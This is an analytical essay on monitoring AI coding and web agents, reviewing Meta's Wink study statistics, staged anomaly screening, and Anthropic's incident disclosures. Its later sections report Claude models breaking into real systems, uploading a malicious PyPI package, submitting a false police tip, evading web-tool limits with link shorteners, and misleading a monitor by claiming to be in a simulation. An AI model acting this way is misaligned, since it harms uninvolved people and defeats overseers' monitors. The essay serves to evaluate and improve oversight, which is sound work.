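Nanda and colleagues report p ≈ 0.00003, but their test treats all 8,032 checks as independent. Each run had between five and six checks on average, and each check read the whole run up to that point, so a single loop could trigger several of them. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

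1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of checks per run and ρ is the correlation between checks in the same run. With m ≈ 5.5 and ρ = 0.5, the p-value rises to about 0.02. If all checks in a run always agreed, it would be about 0.08. Differences in run length would weaken the result further. The advice probably did reduce misbehaviour, but the evidence is much less overwhelming than the published p-value suggests.

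The observer also measured its own success. In the advised runs, the log it read included its earlier advice, which might have changed how it judged later steps.

### The A/B test

The stronger experiment is a 15-day A/B test in which Meta turned Wink on for half of its live traffic.

| Measure | Without Wink | With Wink | Relative change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls that fail | 5.29% | 5.07% | −4.2% | 0.0096 |
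| Tokens per session | not published | not published | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Engineer interventions per session | not published | not published | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Agent running time per session | not published | not published | −4.3% | 0.073 |

Failed tool calls fell by 0.22 percentage points, or about one fewer failure in every 450 calls. The other changes are hard to interpret without absolute figures. If developers stepped in twice per session, for example, a 4.2% drop would save one intervention in every 12 sessions. The drop in interventions is also the weakest of the three results that Nanda and colleagues call significant, because a strict correction for testing four measures would require a p-value below 0.0125.

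These averages include sessions in which Wink gave no advice, so its effect on the sessions where it did is presumably larger. If Wink acted in 29% of sessions and developers intervened equally often in every session, a 4.2% overall drop in interventions would mean a drop of about 14% in the sessions where Wink acted. The true figure is probably lower, since troubled sessions tend to need more interventions.

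None of the four measures shows whether the agent's code was correct. An agent may use fewer tokens because it wastes less effort or because it gives up sooner, so the result is not comparable with the gains in resolve rate from benchmark trials of monitors. It resembles the modest savings from the guard that Li, Xu and colleagues tested on Claude Code.

### Why the 90% recovery rate is weaker evidence

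The best-known figure from the Wink study is that it resolves 90% of the misbehaviours that need a single intervention. It comes from 10,554 runs in the A/B test in which Wink gave advice:

| Interventions in the run | Runs | Judged to have recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5,194 | 90.9% |
| More than one | 5,360 | 79.1% |
| All | 10,554 | 84.9% |

Splitting the runs this way makes the first row look better than it should. If the agent keeps misbehaving after the advice, Wink is likely to intervene again, which moves the run into the second row. The combined figure of 84.9% avoids this problem.

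A language model read the 15 steps after each intervention and judged whether the run had recovered. Nanda and colleagues checked tens of these verdicts by hand and found that about 86% of the "recovered" ones were right. If that rate holds for the first row, 78% of its runs really recovered, plus any that the model wrongly rejected.

The larger problem is that nobody applied the same judge to flagged runs that got no advice, and agents often recover on their own. The shadow test suggests that the advice itself has a much smaller effect, because advice reduced the share of checks that found a problem by less than a fifth. Some of those checks came before any advice could work, but the difference between the two groups should still have been far larger if most misbehaviour continued without advice and stopped with it.

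"Recovered" also means only that the agent stopped the specific misbehaviour and made progress. An agent that keeps rereading a file counts as recovered once it stops and moves on, even if its patch is wrong. This is a much easier standard to meet than the one used for the recovery rate r in the benchmark trials. The study also has no counterpart to the disruption rate d, so its results don't show whether the advice derailed any good runs.

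The most common reason runs didn't recover was that the agent ignored the advice (37%), which was also a frequent problem with Cadence.

### Screening in stages

Having a language model read every session is expensive, so some systems first use a cheaper test to decide which sessions are worth reading. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service of this kind for agents built with Google's development kit. It has three layers:

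1. Statistical tests and small machine-learning models scan the logs for outliers and filter out much of the ordinary traffic.
2. A more thorough analysis reads the flagged sessions, gives a verdict on each and explains it in words.
3. A final analysis examines individual tool calls, including their inputs.

The service looks for unsafe tool use, permission abuse, endless loops, runaway resource use and agents that abandon their assigned role. Like Wink, it works alongside the agent without delaying it, but it reports to a security team, whereas Wink advises the agent.

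An invented example illustrates the trade-off of using a first layer. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 sessions are anomalous. The first layer passes on 80% of the anomalous sessions and 5% of the normal ones. The second layer flags 90% of the anomalous sessions it receives and 5% of the normal ones.

| Setup | Sessions the second layer reads | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
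| Second layer alone | 100,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Both layers | 5,750 | 720 | about 250 | 74% |

Staging cuts the expensive reading by 94% and removes most of the false alarms, but it loses 180 real anomalies. The gain in precision will be smaller if the second layer tends to flag the same normal sessions as the first.

The first layer is most likely to discard anomalies that look statistically ordinary. For example, an airline agent that gives a customer false information about a refund may make the usual number of calls in the usual order, so the session might never reach the second layer.

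Google's overview gives no precision, recall or false-alarm rate for any of the layers. Developers have to apply for access, and anyone who gets it would be wise to measure each layer's accuracy on their own logs.

### Searching logs for rare harm

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The exercises require a model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

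According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of the logs afterwards. Sampling can catch common problems like those in Wink's categories, but it easily misses rare ones. The incidents found by September involved seven runs, and a 10% sample would miss all seven about 48% of the time (0.9⁷).

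Anthropic explained in September that even a targeted search of its logs had missed an incident. The first search used an AI agent to check about 141,000 logs from exercises in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it found three incidents. In August, while collecting logs for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff discovered a set of logs that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

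Anthropic then searched about 481 million logs in two stages. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and kept 9.2 million logs (1.9%). In the second, Claude read those logs and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At one minute per log, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to read those 9.2 million logs.

Even if Claude wrongly flagged only one log in 10,000, reviewers would still have to go through 920 false alarms to find seven real cases. Finding the four incidents again is a fairly weak test of recall, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search.

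The frequency of such behaviour depends heavily on the setting. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a security exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%).

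By contrast, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online digest of Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found restrictions being circumvented in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, so the two rates use different units. If each response had a 0.01% chance of circumventing a restriction, a run of 100 responses would have about a 1% chance of containing at least one case. The rate also excludes any cases that monitoring missed.

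### A false tip that took 72 days to find

The September search was for severe incidents. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder ones, which it grouped into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
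- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of Claude's own web tool

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. Haiku submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page didn't contain a description of the killer.

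Claude submitted the false tip on 18 July. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Nothing outside the log had drawn attention to the tip, so the delay in finding it depended entirely on when somebody searched the log.

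A live monitor could also have missed the false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions told Haiku not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms. A monitor that checked for a list of banned actions might therefore have approved the tip. A lenient goal check might have approved it too, because filling in a form is a plausible example task. To reject it, a monitor would have had to recognise that an invented witness statement could harm people who had nothing to do with the test.

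Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also began changing its training to make the behaviour less likely. In the short term, removing access is more reliable than monitoring because it works even when the monitor fails. But most operators can't do this, because an agent whose job is to use the web needs access.

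### Blocking monitors and human reviewers

After the July disclosure, Anthropic also added a classifier that runs during evaluations. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This can prevent harm that Wink or Google's service would detect only afterwards. A false alarm is more disruptive because it ends the whole run, but losing one evaluation run is less serious than losing a customer's half-finished work.

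When Anthropic trains models, it uses a version of this classifier modified to avoid rewarding them for evading it. A model in training could learn to misbehave in ways the classifier doesn't catch, which would make the logs look cleaner without making the model safer.

Human reviewers can also wrongly dismiss correct alerts. Anthropic's automated monitors flag faulty training environments, such as tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and a person reviews each flag. By spring 2026, faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. During a freeze of about a month, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using. It later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It doesn't report how often this happened or how many hours the reviews took. These flags concern training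 tasks rather than agents' daily work, but a security team with a long queue of alerts could easily make the same mistake.

### When the agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents disclosed in July. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that ship with its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. These results are encouraging but limited, because the tests cover very few incidents and the company built the new monitors after learning about those incidents.

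The most instructive result is that a monitor missed the worst incident. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. The monitor, which read this reasoning in the finished log, accepted the claim and concluded that the actions were doing no real harm.

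A thought-action check would have had the same weakness, because attacking a simulated target is consistent with believing that it is simulated. But that belief doesn't seem to have caused the attack. When researchers edited the log to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual tool results from the incident without the earlier reasoning were much more likely to recognise the systems as real. This fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that models judge an action more accurately in a new conversation. It also suggests a monitor should judge the actions and results separately before it reads the agent's explanation.

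Human investigators made a similar mistake. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

### What deployed logs leave out

A company that controls the model, the scaffold and the evaluations has unusually complete logs, while many other operators have to piece theirs together. In *Tracing the Messy Middle*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 51 sessions with four coding agents over 93 days. They compared the agents' own session logs with those of a gateway, a program that passes requests to the model provider.

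The gateway recorded only 91 of 6,775 requests because the rest went through subscription accounts that bypassed it. A detector that read only the gateway's log would have missed 98.7% of the requests. In a separate test of 60 requests, the agent's log named Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, but the gateway's log showed MiniMax-M2.7 because the gateway had switched models. An analyst who relied on the agent's log would have attributed the agent's behavior to the wrong model.

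This was one small deployment, so the percentages won't apply everywhere. A more general problem is that neither log recorded whether a session led to code that anyone accepted. If an agent works for hours and produces nothing, there is no patch to examine, and at first the session looks the same as one whose patch arrives the next day.

Without a link to outcomes, a team can't tell whether a check improved the agent's work. Hou and colleagues warn that even with one, changes in the mix of tasks, the model or the users' skill can distort a comparison of the weeks before and after a check is added. The distortion could be large. Meta's agent failed to follow instructions in 18.7% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.2% with Claude Opus 4.5, a relative difference of 29%, which is far larger than any effect in the A/B test. A team that switched models in the same month as it installed a monitor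 could easily credit the monitor with the new model's improvement.
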